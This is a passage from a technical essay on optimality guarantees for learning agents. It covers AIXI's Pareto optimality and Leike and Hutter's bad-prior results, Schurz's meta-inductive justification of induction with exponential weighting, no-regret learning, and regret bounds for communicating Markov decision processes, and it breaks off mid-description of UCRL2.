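Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proves in a few lines that AIXI is Pareto optimal. If some policy did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one, it would have a higher weighted average, because every environment has a positive weight. But AIXI has the highest weighted average by definition. The proof works for any prior that gives every environment some weight.

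**Balanced Pareto optimality.** A policy might lose a little in one environment to gain a lot in others, and ordinary Pareto optimality does not rule this out. Hutter showed that, for any rival policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\big(V_\nu^{\text{AIXI}}-V_\nu^{\pi}\big)\ge 0$$

so a rival's weighted gains can never exceed its weighted losses. Suppose a rival loses 0.01 in an environment with a complexity of 20 bits and gains in only one other. If the other has a complexity of 15 bits, the gain is at most 0.01/32, or about 0.0003. If it has 25 bits, the gain can be as large as 0.32. AIXI gives up reward in complex worlds to do well in simple ones.

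**Correct prediction of its own value.** As AIXI acts, the value that it expects from its own policy converges to the true value, with probability 1:

$$V_\xi^{\text{AIXI}}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\text{AIXI}}(h_{<t})\to 0$$

The literature calls this on-policy convergence. It does not apply to actions that AIXI does not take. Similarly, someone who has lunch at the same café every day will learn exactly how good the lunches are without finding out that the place next door is better.

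Hutter also proved that if some policy reaches the optimal average reward in every environment in a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class does too. No policy does this for the class of all computable environments, because that class includes both versions of the Heaven or Hell problem.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that Pareto optimality is trivial in any class that contains all computable environments, because *every* policy has it.

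Let $\pi$ be any deterministic policy, and suppose another deterministic policy $\tilde\pi$ has at least as high a value in every environment and a higher value in one. Then there must be some history $h'$ that both policies could produce, after which they choose different actions at a step $k$, while future rewards still count.

Now build an environment $\mu$ around that disagreement. For the first $k-1$ steps it returns the percepts recorded in $h'$, whatever the agent does. Both policies therefore act identically up to step $k$ and collect the same rewards. At step $k$, if the agent takes the action $\pi(h')$, it gets a reward of 1 forever. If it takes any other action, it gets 0 forever. The difference in value is

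$$V_\mu^{\pi}-V_\mu^{\tilde\pi}=\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t=k}^{\infty}\gamma_t>0$$

The challenger policy does worse in $\mu$, which contradicts the assumption that it does at least as well in every environment. The gap need not be small. With a discount factor of 0.99, two policies that first differ at the hundredth step have values 0.37 apart in this environment.

The environment $\mu$ is computable even if $\pi$ is not, since a program for it needs to store only one finite history and one action. It also has finitely many states: one for each step of the replay, one for heaven and one for hell. Every policy would therefore still be Pareto optimal if the class were restricted to finite-state environments that the agent only partially observes.

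Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is true, but the same holds for a robot that never moves. For any policy that sometimes moves, some environment rewards staying still and punishes that policy's first movement, so the policy cannot match the robot everywhere. In general, no policy can improve on another without doing worse in at least one environment. Unlike Wolpert's result, this one uses no weights and does not say that policies are equally good on average. In a class with a single environment, only the best policies are Pareto optimal, but the class of all computable environments is so rich that the criterion excludes no policy.

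Balanced Pareto optimality is not trivial in this way, because it compares weighted sums, and most policies fail it. But the weights depend on the choice of universal machine, so the criterion's usefulness as a guarantee depends on whether that choice matters as little for AIXI as it does for prediction.

### The indifference prior

The choice of universal machine matters a great deal. Leike and Hutter first consider an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions, 0 and 1. They construct a universal machine that reads the first $m$ bits of its program as a scrambling key. If bit $t$ of the key is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action at step $t$ for the other one. It then runs the rest of the program as usual on the scrambled actions.

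All $2^m$ keys have the same weight. Whatever the agent does, the environment behind the scrambler is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected rewards. Every policy is therefore optimal under this prior, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The prior is still universal, because it gives positive weight to every computable environment.

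The machine is contrived, because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime. If the agent runs for more than $m$ steps on the same machine, the theorem no longer applies.

### The dogmatic prior

The second construction doesn't need a finite lifetime. Take any computable policy $\pi$ and any universal mixture $\xi$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$ and pays 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Then mix the two, for some small number $\varepsilon$:

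$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is a universal mixture too, because it contains $\xi$ and so gives every computable environment some weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts predict the same percepts with the same probabilities, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. Relative to each other, they keep their initial shares for good:

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\ \text{ for } \nu,\qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\ \text{ for } \xi$$

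With $\varepsilon=0.1$, these shares are about 0.909 and 0.091. Suppose the agent considers a departure from $\pi$. If $\nu$ is right, the departure is worth 0. If $\xi$ is right, it is worth at most 1, the highest possible value. The expected value is therefore at most

$$0.909\times 0+0.091\times 1=0.091$$

If the agent follows $\pi$, its expected reward is the same under both parts of the mixture and equals the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$. As long as this value is above 0.1, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one. The agent may depart from $\pi$ only when the value falls to this threshold or below, and the designer can make the threshold as low as they like by choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic.

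The agent makes no error of reasoning here. Like the gambler who believes that a bad machine B would also shut down machine A, it never tests its belief, so it never gets any evidence against it.

Leike and Hutter apply the result to sequence prediction, a task that Solomonoff's prior handles well. The reward is 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and $\pi$ is a policy that gets only every third bit right, so its average reward is 1/3, well above 0.1. Under a prior that is dogmatic about $\pi$, AIXI also gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than random guessing. By on-policy convergence, AIXI comes to expect a reward of 0 for its wrong answers. Since there are only two possible answers, it effectively knows the right one but does not give it. Only an agent that looks just one step ahead avoids this problem, because later rewards don't affect its choices.

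The same construction can keep AIXI pulling any bandit arm that gives some reward, or repeating any loop in a Markov decision process that does. It works against Bayesian agents in general, although Leike and Hutter note an exception for ergodic processes, in which no state is a permanent trap, if the agent's horizon keeps growing.

This prior is very close to an ordinary one by the standards of the invariance theorem. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\xi'$ gives each environment at least a twentieth of the weight that $\xi$ gives it. For a pure predictor, that raises the bound on the number of errors by $\log_2 20$, or about four. The same change of prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy for as long as that policy yields reward. This example shows that there cannot be an invariance theorem for AIXI.

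### Intelligence scores

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a numerical measure of intelligence based on the same mixture. A policy's score is its value under the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the test, and the policies with the highest score are exactly the balanced Pareto optimal ones. Leike and Hutter use the result on dogmatic priors to show that an AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They pick a computable policy with a terrible score and make AIXI dogmatic about it.

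Even if AIXI itself is unchanged, the prior used to score it can be chosen so that it scores badly. If AIXI's first action is $a_1$, the prior can give 99% of the weight to an environment where $a_1$ leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal prior makes its score nearly the highest possible.

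A score on this scale therefore depends on the tester's prior as well as the policy, so it isn't an objective measure of intelligence. It can still be useful, since examinations also reflect what the examiner thinks is important.

### Should the prior carry the assumptions?

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine. A committed Bayesian can accept this. Hutter had already suggested in 2003 that one might regard AIXI as "optimal by construction", like the standard Bayesian solution to bandit problems, which starts from a uniform prior over each arm's chance of paying out. Few people object that this solution would fail under some other prior. On this view, designers should state their assumptions in the prior, and an agent behaves correctly when it avoids a hell that its prior makes likely.

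That seems right as a defence of Bayesian decision-making, but it gives up much of what made AIXI attractive. Hutter presented AIXI as a theory with no adjustable parameters, whose only assumption about the environment was that it is computable. For an agent that acts, the choice of machine is a further assumption, which a designer can make without noticing.

A guarantee relative to a prior does imply something about the true environment $\mu$. The implication comes from the same step that takes Kosoy from an average over $N$ processes to a worst case. For any comparison policy $\tilde\pi$, Hutter shows that the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ satisfies

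$$V_\mu^*-V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}\ \le\ \frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_\nu w(\nu)\big(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the best possible value. If some policy falls short of the optimum by 0.001 on average and $\mu$ has a weight of 0.01, then the Bayesian agent falls short by at most 0.1 in $\mu$. If $\mu$ takes 20 bits to describe, however, its weight is about one in a million and the bound is above 1,000, which is useless for values between 0 and 1. In Solomonoff's bound, a complexity of $K$ bits costs $K$ errors. Here it costs a factor of $2^K$, so a designer who wants a meaningful guarantee has to give the truth a substantial weight from the start.

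### Looking for a natural machine

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" universal machine, which might avoid the trouble that perverse machines cause. Markus Müller made what Leike and Hutter call a remarkable attempt in 2010. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and wanted to measure how natural each machine was by its long-run share of the time. A machine would have a large share if many others could easily simulate it. The attempt failed because the process has no stable distribution that would define these shares.

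Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some reference machine. This moves the question to the choice of reference machine. It also does little to exclude the dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter calculate that, for $\varepsilon=0.1$, the dogmatic machine needs only about four extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe $\pi$, but this description is short if $\pi$ is a simple policy such as "do nothing".

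The designer can't avoid choosing a universal machine by averaging over all of them either. Young proves that any weighted mixture of Solomonoff priors that includes every universal machine is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, so picking the weights still amounts to picking a machine.

Most people who have thought about it probably suspect that an ordinary programming language would avoid the problem. Participants in the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* guess that the problem arises only in a language designed to cause it, and agree that they cannot prove this. The guess is plausible for the dogmatic prior, which gives one peculiar environment ten times the weight of everything else, but it is less reassuring about milder biases. For instance, no theorem establishes how cautious or reckless AIXI would be on a machine based on C++, and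 its exploration depends on this.

### A learning phase

One participant in the same discussion would accept an imperfect prior and correct it by training. During a "pure learning" phase, human operators would override the agent's choices to make it try a variety of actions until the evidence outweighed the prior.

This works on the dogmatic prior as Leike and Hutter define it. If the operators make the agent depart from $\pi$ once and it then receives any positive reward, that reward refutes the environment $\nu$, which gave it probability zero. But a slightly different environment could leave the first thousand departures unpunished and punish the next one. It is just as computable, and a prior can give it just as much weight. So no learning phase is long enough to work for every universal prior.

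Another participant objects, without relying on such tricks, that some actions are too dangerous to try even under supervision. An agent might give a large weight to a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun, and no safe training could refute this. The objector concludes that the agent needs a better prior, and that with a good enough one it would explore sensibly without being forced. The first participant replies that even with a correct formula for the prior, an agent with limited computing power would need a learning phase, because it would at first use only a rough approximation of the formula.

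Both are partly right. Forced exploration can remove errors that the agent can test with little loss, which is probably most of them. For the rest, the guarantee still depends on the prior.

### What later work uses instead

Researchers on universal agents have not agreed on a replacement for Pareto optimality. In the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike judges asymptotic optimality to be the only nontrivial criterion for general environments that does not depend on a prior. It compares the agent's long-run performance with the best the agent can still do. AIXI fails to meet this criterion in some computable environments. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, found that AIXI is suboptimal in some cases five years before the work on bad priors.

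The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe several such agents. BayesExp acts like AIXI until it expects to learn more than a set amount from exploring, then spends a while only gathering information. Another agent uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that this method achieves a form of asymptotic optimality in any countable class that contains the true environment.

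Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.1$, about one random draw in eleven picks an environment from the ordinary part of the mixture. The agent then acts without regard to the threat. If the threat was empty, the agent soon finds out, and if it was real, the agent ends up in hell.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which the shortfall must eventually stay within a margin $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. The paper cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy achieves this for margins below 1/4. AIXI is deterministic, so choosing a more natural machine would not let it meet the standard at those margins. Kim and Lee's own agent keeps no model of the environment. It predicts its future reward for each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but at a small fixed rate it acts at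 random. Kim and Lee prove that it can meet the standard for any margin, provided that its predictors include the true one. They also show that any policy that meets the standard comes, in the limit, within the same margin of the best value under the mixture. In the long run, such a policy therefore does nearly as well as AIXI by the measure AIXI is designed to maximize.

These results hold only in the limit. Leike's thesis notes that bounds for a finite number of steps are impossible in general environments without further assumptions, and leaves open what a good criterion would be. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's optimality results, alongside a warning about the dogmatic prior.

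*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) keeps the broad Bayesian prior and adds a mentor. Its performance bound depends on the weight that the prior gives to the true environment. In its first $T$ steps, the agent explores under the mentor's control for on the order of $T^{2/3}\log T$ steps, a share that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The agent's safety depends partly on its taking the possibility of hell seriously. Because its prior covers all conceivable environments, the agent can never rule out that something new will bring the lowest possible reward from then on.

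## Guarantees relative to rival methods: Schurz's meta-induction

AIXI's guarantee holds relative to a prior, and a bad prior can make it worthless. Another kind of guarantee, which needs no prior over environments, is that the learner will do nearly as well as the best method on a list of rivals, whatever happens. Theorems of this kind come from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz argues that they also solve Hume's problem of induction.

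### Optimal rather than reliable

Defending induction by citing its past success is circular. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) repeats Wesley Salmon's point that one could defend counter-induction in the same circular way. Counter-induction predicts the opposite of what the past suggests. It has failed so far, so by its own rule it will succeed from now on.

Schurz accepts that nobody can prove in advance that induction is reliable, because in some possible worlds every method fails. He tries instead to prove that a method is optimal, meaning that no available method does better. Hans Reichenbach attempted this in the 1930s. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, quotes Reichenbach's analogy of a doctor who can't say whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. Reichenbach thought induction was like the operation, because it would succeed if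 the world is regular and no method would succeed otherwise.

The last part is false. In an irregular world, a clairvoyant could still foresee every event, and no a priori argument excludes clairvoyants. Schurz responds by applying induction to methods instead of events. A forecaster who keeps score of everyone's predictions would notice the clairvoyant's success and copy the clairvoyant's predictions. Schurz calls this meta-induction, and calls ordinary induction about events object-induction.

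### The prediction game

In each round of a prediction game, $m$ methods predict the next event, which is a number between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no events, coded as 1 and 0, a prediction can be a probability. The methods could include weather models, astrologers and other meta-inductive methods. A method is accessible if the forecaster can see its predictions or run it, even without understanding how it works. Schurz leaves out inaccessible methods because a forecaster could not use them.

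Losses lie between 0 and 1, and the loss function has to be convex, which means that the loss of a weighted average of predictions is never greater than the weighted average of their losses. Suppose the event is 1 and two methods predict 0 and 1. Their squared errors are 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5, but the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.25. The success rate of a method $M$ after $n$ rounds is its average score:

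$$\mathrm{suc}_n(M)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(1-\mathrm{loss}(\mathrm{pred}_t(M),e_t)\big)$$

A method is access-optimal if, in every prediction game, it is at least as successful in the long run as every method accessible to it.

### Why copying the leader fails

The simplest meta-inductive method, "imitate the best", copies whichever method has the highest success rate so far. It often works well, but an adversary can make it fail. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers a pool of two methods, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. The imitator copies the first method when they are tied, and the adversary always chooses the event that makes the imitator wrong. The events are then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Each constant method is right half of the time, and the imitator is never right.

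The same adversary defeats every deterministic rule that has to answer 0 or 1, because it can always make the event the opposite of the rule's answer. A forecaster who may answer 0.5 can avoid this. Under absolute error, the loss from that answer is 0.5 whatever happens, which is no worse than the average loss of the two constant methods.

### Exponential weighting

The rule that Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, recommends predicts a weighted average of all the methods' predictions. If $S_n(M_i)$ is the total score of method $M_i$ after $n$ rounds, its weight is

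$$w_n(M_i)=\frac{e^{\eta S_n(M_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{\eta S_n(M_j)}},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{n+1}}$$

The number $\eta$ controls how strongly differences in score affect the forecaster's weights. With two methods and 100 rounds, it is about 0.23. A method with a score of 55 then has 76% of the weight against a rival with 50, and a method with a score of 70 has 99% against the same rival.

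For every sequence of events and every pool of $m$ methods, the meta-inductivist (MI) satisfies

$$\max_i\,\mathrm{suc}_n(M_i)-\mathrm{suc}_n(\mathrm{MI})\ \le\ 1.77\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

The left side is the regret per round relative to the best method in hindsight. The bound has these values:

| Methods in the pool | After 1,000 rounds | After 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.0085 |
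| 1,000 | 0.147 | 0.0147 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.208 | 0.0208 |

Increasing the number of rounds 100-fold makes the margin ten times smaller, while increasing the number of methods 100,000-fold makes it only about two and a half times larger. The bound also depends on how the methods are weighted. Sterkenburg gives a bound of $\sqrt{m/n}$ for a simpler rule that weights each method by how far it is ahead of the meta-inductivist. With 1,000 methods and 1,000 rounds, that bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

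The short-run bound is also essential to Schurz's philosophical argument. As Sterkenburg points out, a forecaster could make arbitrary predictions for any fixed number of rounds and still be optimal in the long run, so long-run optimality alone cannot justify any particular prediction.

### Why the bound holds

The proof is short if $\eta$ stays fixed. Let $L_n(i)$ be the total loss of method $i$. Since each score is 1 minus a loss, weighting by $e^{\eta S_n}$ comes to the same thing as weighting by $e^{-\eta L_n}$. Now track the sum of these weights before normalization:

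$$W_n=\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{-\eta L_n(i)}$$

This sum starts at $m$ and is never smaller than the best method's own term, $e^{-\eta L_n^*}$, where $L_n^*$ is the smallest total loss.

In each round, $W$ shrinks by a factor that depends on how badly the methods did. If $\bar\ell$ is the weighted average of their losses, a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that the factor is at most $e^{-\eta\bar\ell+\eta^2/8}$. By convexity, the meta-inductivist's own loss is at most $\bar\ell$. Over $n$ rounds, therefore,

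$$e^{-\eta L_n^*}\ \le\ W_n\ \le\ m\,e^{-\eta L_n(\mathrm{MI})+n\eta^2/8}$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$L_n(\mathrm{MI})-L_n^*\ \le\ \frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\frac{n\eta}{8}$$

The best choice is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln m/n}$, which makes the regret per round at most $\sqrt{\ln m/(2n)}$, or about 0.034 for ten methods and 1,000 rounds. Schurz's constant is larger because his forecaster isn't given the number of rounds in advance and has to adjust $\eta$ along the way.

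An adversary can make the meta-inductivist lose heavily only in rounds where the methods with most of the weight also lose heavily. Each such round shrinks $W$, but $W$ can't fall below the best method's term, so the adversary can't keep causing the meta-inductivist heavy losses without causing the best method losses too.

The proof assigns no probabilities to sequences of events. The losses can be any numbers between 0 and 1, even ones chosen by an enemy who knows the weights. The bound holds in each world separately, whereas Wolpert's criticism of Schurz is based on averages over all worlds.

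The equal initial weights of $1/m$ are the only thing like a prior here. If the initial weights are unequal, $\ln m$ is replaced by $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the best method's initial weight. The bound for Solomonoff's predictor has the same mild, logarithmic dependence on the initial weight of the truth, which is smaller when the truth is more complex. Sterkenburg shows that the connection is exact for one loss function, the negative logarithm of the probability that a method gave to the actual event. With $\eta=1$, exponential weighting is then Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the methods, and its total excess loss never exceeds $\ln m$, even if every method in the pool is wrong about the world.

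The guarantee is only comparative, so it can be worth little. If the best of ten methods has a success rate of 0.5 after 1,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist is guaranteed a rate of at least 0.415. Schurz stresses that meta-induction can't succeed without competent methods to draw on, and recommends it as an addition to a forecaster's existing tools.

### Yes-or-no predictions

Sometimes a forecaster can't give an intermediate answer. There are two standard ways to recover the guarantee in such cases.

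A forecaster can randomize its predictions, for example by predicting rain with probability 0.7 when methods with 70% of the weight predict rain. Its expected success rate then meets the same bound, even for nonconvex loss functions. This guarantee requires that the event not depend on the random draw, because an adversary who sees the draw first can still make every prediction wrong. Schurz finds this condition unacceptable in an answer to Hume, because Hume would not grant any such assumption about the world.

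Schurz prefers to pool the predictions of $k$ meta-inductivists. If there are ten and 70% of the weight is on rain, seven predict rain and three predict no rain. Rounding to whole forecasters puts their average success rate at most a further $1/(2k)$ below the ideal, which is 0.05 for ten forecasters and 0.005 for a hundred. This guarantee holds against any adversary, but it covers only the group's average, since the adversary can still make one chosen member wrong every time. It could be useful to a fund that spreads its money over many bets, but is of little help to a single robot that has to turn left or right. Sterkenburg regards the collective as an imperfect way of simulating probabilistic predictions and would rather let the forecaster state probabilities directly.

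### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

The bound doesn't favour ordinary induction. If astrologers had the best record, a meta-inductivist would follow astrologers. Schurz therefore argues in two steps:

1. Mathematics shows, without any assumption about the world, that meta-induction is optimal among accessible methods, so it is rational to follow it.
2. Experience shows that methods based on ordinary induction have been more successful so far than accessible non-inductive ones. Meta-induction therefore justifies continuing to favour them.

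The second step relies on past success, but Schurz says this isn't circular because the first step has already justified learning from past success.

Sterkenburg accepts much of this but thinks the second step needs a stronger premise. Ordinary induction could have the best record and still have less weight than many mediocre rivals combined, so the meta-inductivist might predict the opposite of what induction predicts. Induction must therefore be so far ahead that it has nearly all the weight. Even then, in Sterkenburg's view, the argument only justifies following induction for now, because the meta-inductivist would abandon it if it lost its lead. He adds in *On Explaining the Success of Induction* (2021) that Schurz's argument does not justify assuming that the environment is favorable to induction.

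Schurz's 2024 paper in the journal *Erkenntnis* separates the complaint that the justification holds only at the present time from the complaint that it covers only the next event. He answers the first by pointing out that any justification from experience depends on the evidence so far, as does every scientific theory.

Schurz takes the complaint about the next event more seriously, and answers it by having methods also compete at predicting events in the distant future. Nobody has to wait for the results, because the methods can "predict" past events that their designers did not use, such as ice ages about 100,000 years apart. Suppose that, in many such games, the meta-inductivist's probabilities turn out to depend only on how often an event has occurred, and not on the order or the dates, a property statisticians call exchangeability. After two black ravens and one white one, the fourth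 raven and the seventh would then have the same probability of being black. Schurz argues that someone who has to act on some set of probabilities is then justified in using these for later dates too.

The pool must contain methods that would reveal a change. Suppose the probability of a tornado will jump from 0.1 to 0.9 in fifty rounds. A method that always gives tornadoes a high probability will do badly in games about the near future and well in games about the distant future. The meta-inductivist's probabilities will then depend on the date and so fail the test.

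The pool must also contain a simple rule that projects observed frequencies, and this rule has to gain more weight than worse methods. Schurz's example of how fast this happens looks too optimistic. It has 100 methods, an event with a probability of 0.7, and a rival that is off by 0.2 in 40% of the rounds. He calculates that after 1,000 rounds the frequency rule has over 11,000 times the rival's weight. But the expected extra squared error in an affected round is $0.2^2=0.04$, not the 0.124 he uses, and with this correction the ratio is only about 18. The argument still holds, but the separation he describes takes roughly 10,000 rounds.

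Schurz concedes that track records cover only the known past, so they can support claims only about comparable stretches of the future. He calls such claims weak generalizations and gives "all ravens are black" as an example. A strong generalization, such as "all salt dissolves in water", covers the infinite future. Both kinds make the same testable predictions, so no track record can show that a strong generalization is probably true. Showing that requires an inference to the best explanation, which he admits is controversial and harder to justify. This limit matters very little for a learning agent, since no agent has to act over an infinite future.

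Henderson argues that the second step fails even for the next event. Careful scientific reasoning and a coin toss may happen to give the same prediction, but that doesn't justify tossing the coin. In her view, agreement between two methods transfers justification from one to the other only if there is a good reason why they agree. Meta-induction succeeds by using the successes of ordinary induction, whereas ordinary induction succeeds, if it does, because the world is regular. The justification would therefore have to pass from ordinary induction to meta-induction, rather than the reverse.

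Her objection is convincing against Schurz's solution to Hume's problem, but it does not affect the guarantee. A designer who wants the guarantee can have the agent follow meta-induction itself.

### Methods that switch

*Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi 2025) raises a problem based on a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. A method could have agreed with ordinary induction in every round so far but predict the opposite in the next one. Its track record would be identical, so a meta-inductivist would have to give it the same weight. Bakshi concludes that meta-induction can't single out ordinary induction, even for now.

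One of Schurz's replies is to exclude such methods from the pool because they have higher Kolmogorov complexity, meaning they need longer descriptions. Bakshi objects that preferring simple methods assumes something about the world, which the argument was supposed to avoid. That objection seems right, and using Kolmogorov complexity also brings back the problem of choosing a universal machine.

Schurz's other reply, which is to include the switching methods among the competitors, is more useful to a designer. Suppose there are ten basic methods, and the forecaster wants to compete with every method that switches between them exactly five times in 100,000 rounds. There are about $5\times10^{28}$ such methods, but the logarithm of that number is only 66, so the bound is about 0.045. Schurz reports that the forecaster only has to track the basic methods, as long as the number of switches grows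 more slowly than the number of rounds. The bound limits the loss from having followed the wrong method, but it can't be used to determine whether the next emerald will be green.

### How large the pool can be

The pool of methods can't be unlimited. There are $2^n$ possible yes-or-no sequences of length $n$, so a pool with one method for each sequence always contains a method that is right every time. But if the events are tosses of a fair coin, no forecaster can expect to be right more than half of the time. With $m=2^n$, the bound is about 1.47 for every $n$, which is uninformative because two success rates can't differ by more than 1. A guarantee relative to *all* methods would be a guarantee of success in every world, which the no-free-lunch theorems rule out.

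Critics have objected that a finite pool is too restrictive. Schurz replies that people can only keep track of finitely many methods, and the same is true of any real machine. But new methods appear over time, and Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* (2019) objects that optimality has to survive an expanding pool. Schurz cites a theorem that covers pools that grow without limit, as long as they grow more slowly than exponentially. The theorem therefore covers a pool that reaches $n^2$ methods after $n$ rounds, but not one that doubles every round.

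The guarantee also extends from predictions to actions, since choosing an action is formally like predicting that it will be the most successful one. If the agent sees only the reward of the action it took, as in a bandit, it must give some weight to actions regardless of their past success, and the bound becomes slightly worse. The comparison still uses the rewards that were available in each round, so it is a weak standard for an agent whose actions change later rewards.

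### A no-regret rule that earns nothing

Much of the literature uses a very simple pool of methods, each of which takes the same action every time. A rule is no-regret if its long-run average reward is at least as high as that of the best fixed action or fixed mixture of actions. Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026), in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?*, show that this guarantee can be very weak.

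In one continuous-time setting, learners divide their choice between actions and see every action's payoff. The standard no-regret rule here is replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of exponential weighting. In one environment, two actions have payoffs of $\sin t$ and $-\sin t$. Each action averages 0 over a full cycle, so a rule needs only an average of 0 to have no regret. Replicator dynamics averages exactly 0. Three other rules without the no-regret guarantee earn about 0.18, 0.18 and 0.33 on average. A learner that always held the better action would average $2/\pi$, about 0.64.

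Replicator dynamics fails here because it weights each action by its accumulated payoff, which lags behind the current payoff. If the two actions start with equal weight, the difference between their shares at time $t$ is $\tanh(1-\cos t)$, so the average reward over a cycle is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\sin t\,\tanh(1-\cos t)\,dt=0$$

The learner gains during the first half of the cycle. In the second half it still favours the first action, whose payoff is now negative, and loses everything it gained.

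The ranking is different in another environment, where the payoffs are $\sin t$ and a constant 0.5. The best fixed action earns 0.5, and replicator dynamics matches this in the long run. The other three rules earn about 0.37, 0.45 and 0.47. The regret guarantee therefore protects the learner from doing worse than a good fixed action, but it does not ensure that the learner earns much when no fixed action is good.

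Two no-regret rules can also differ in how much they earn. Abdelraouf and Shamma prove that a modified version of replicator dynamics, which gives extra weight to recent payoffs, has always earned at least as much as the standard version at every point in time, whatever the payoffs. They call this a free lunch. The result depends on continuous time, in which the learner can react to a payoff while it is still coming in. In a game played in rounds, extra weight on the latest payoff makes the learner earn less if the payoffs reverse every round.

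This is consistent with Schurz's theorem, which allows the pool to contain any accessible method, including rules that learn. In a version of the first environment with short rounds, a meta-inductivist whose pool contains only the two fixed actions has a guarantee of about 0. Adding the best of the three other rules to the pool raises the guarantee to about 0.33, minus a margin that shrinks with more rounds.

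## Guarantees that assume mistakes can be undone

Schurz's guarantee compares rewards round by round, so it ignores the effect of an action on later rewards. Most regret theorems in reinforcement learning include this effect, because they compare the agent with the best policy for the true environment over the whole run. They get sublinear regret by assuming that no mistake is permanent, either because the agent can return to any state it has left or because somebody puts it back at the start.

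### Communicating and ergodic processes

In a finite Markov decision process with $S$ states and $A$ actions, taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives a mean reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 and leads to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$.

The process is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how long this can take by the diameter:

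$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb E\big[T(s'\mid \pi,s)\big]$$

Here $T(s'\mid\pi,s)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $s$ to $s'$. The diameter is finite exactly when the process is communicating. Ergodicity is a stronger condition, which requires that *every* policy eventually reach every state. Hutter instead calls a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, which for finite processes is equivalent to being communicating.

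For example, a robot moves around a loop of four places:

$$\text{dock}\to\text{corridor}\to\text{packing table}\to\text{cellar}\to\text{dock}$$

In each place the robot can stay or move on. Staying at the packing table earns 0.6 per step. Moving earns nothing, and neither does staying at the dock or in the corridor. The robot doesn't know what staying in the cellar earns. The longest trip, from any place to the one just before it, takes three steps, so the diameter is 3. The process is communicating but not ergodic, because a robot that always stays put never reaches the other places.

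If the cellar gives no reward, the robot loses 3 units of reward finding this out, because it spends five steps away from the table: one to go down, one to try staying, and three to get back. Without the arrow from the cellar to the dock, the diameter is infinite, and the robot loses 0.6 per step forever if it tries the same experiment. But if it never goes down and the cellar gives a reward of 1 per step, it loses 0.4 per step. No learner has sublinear regret in both cases, so removing one arrow has recreated the Heaven or Hell problem.

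### How UCRL2 works

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's algorithm, UCRL2, knows only the states, the actions and a permitted failure probability $\delta$. It works in episodes, each with four steps:

1. **Estimate.** For each state and action, the algorithm computes the average reward and the frequency of each next state over the $N$ times it has tried that action there.
2. **Build a confidence set.** It considers every process whose rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde p$ are close enough to the estimates $\hat r$ and $\hat p$. At step $t$, the limits are

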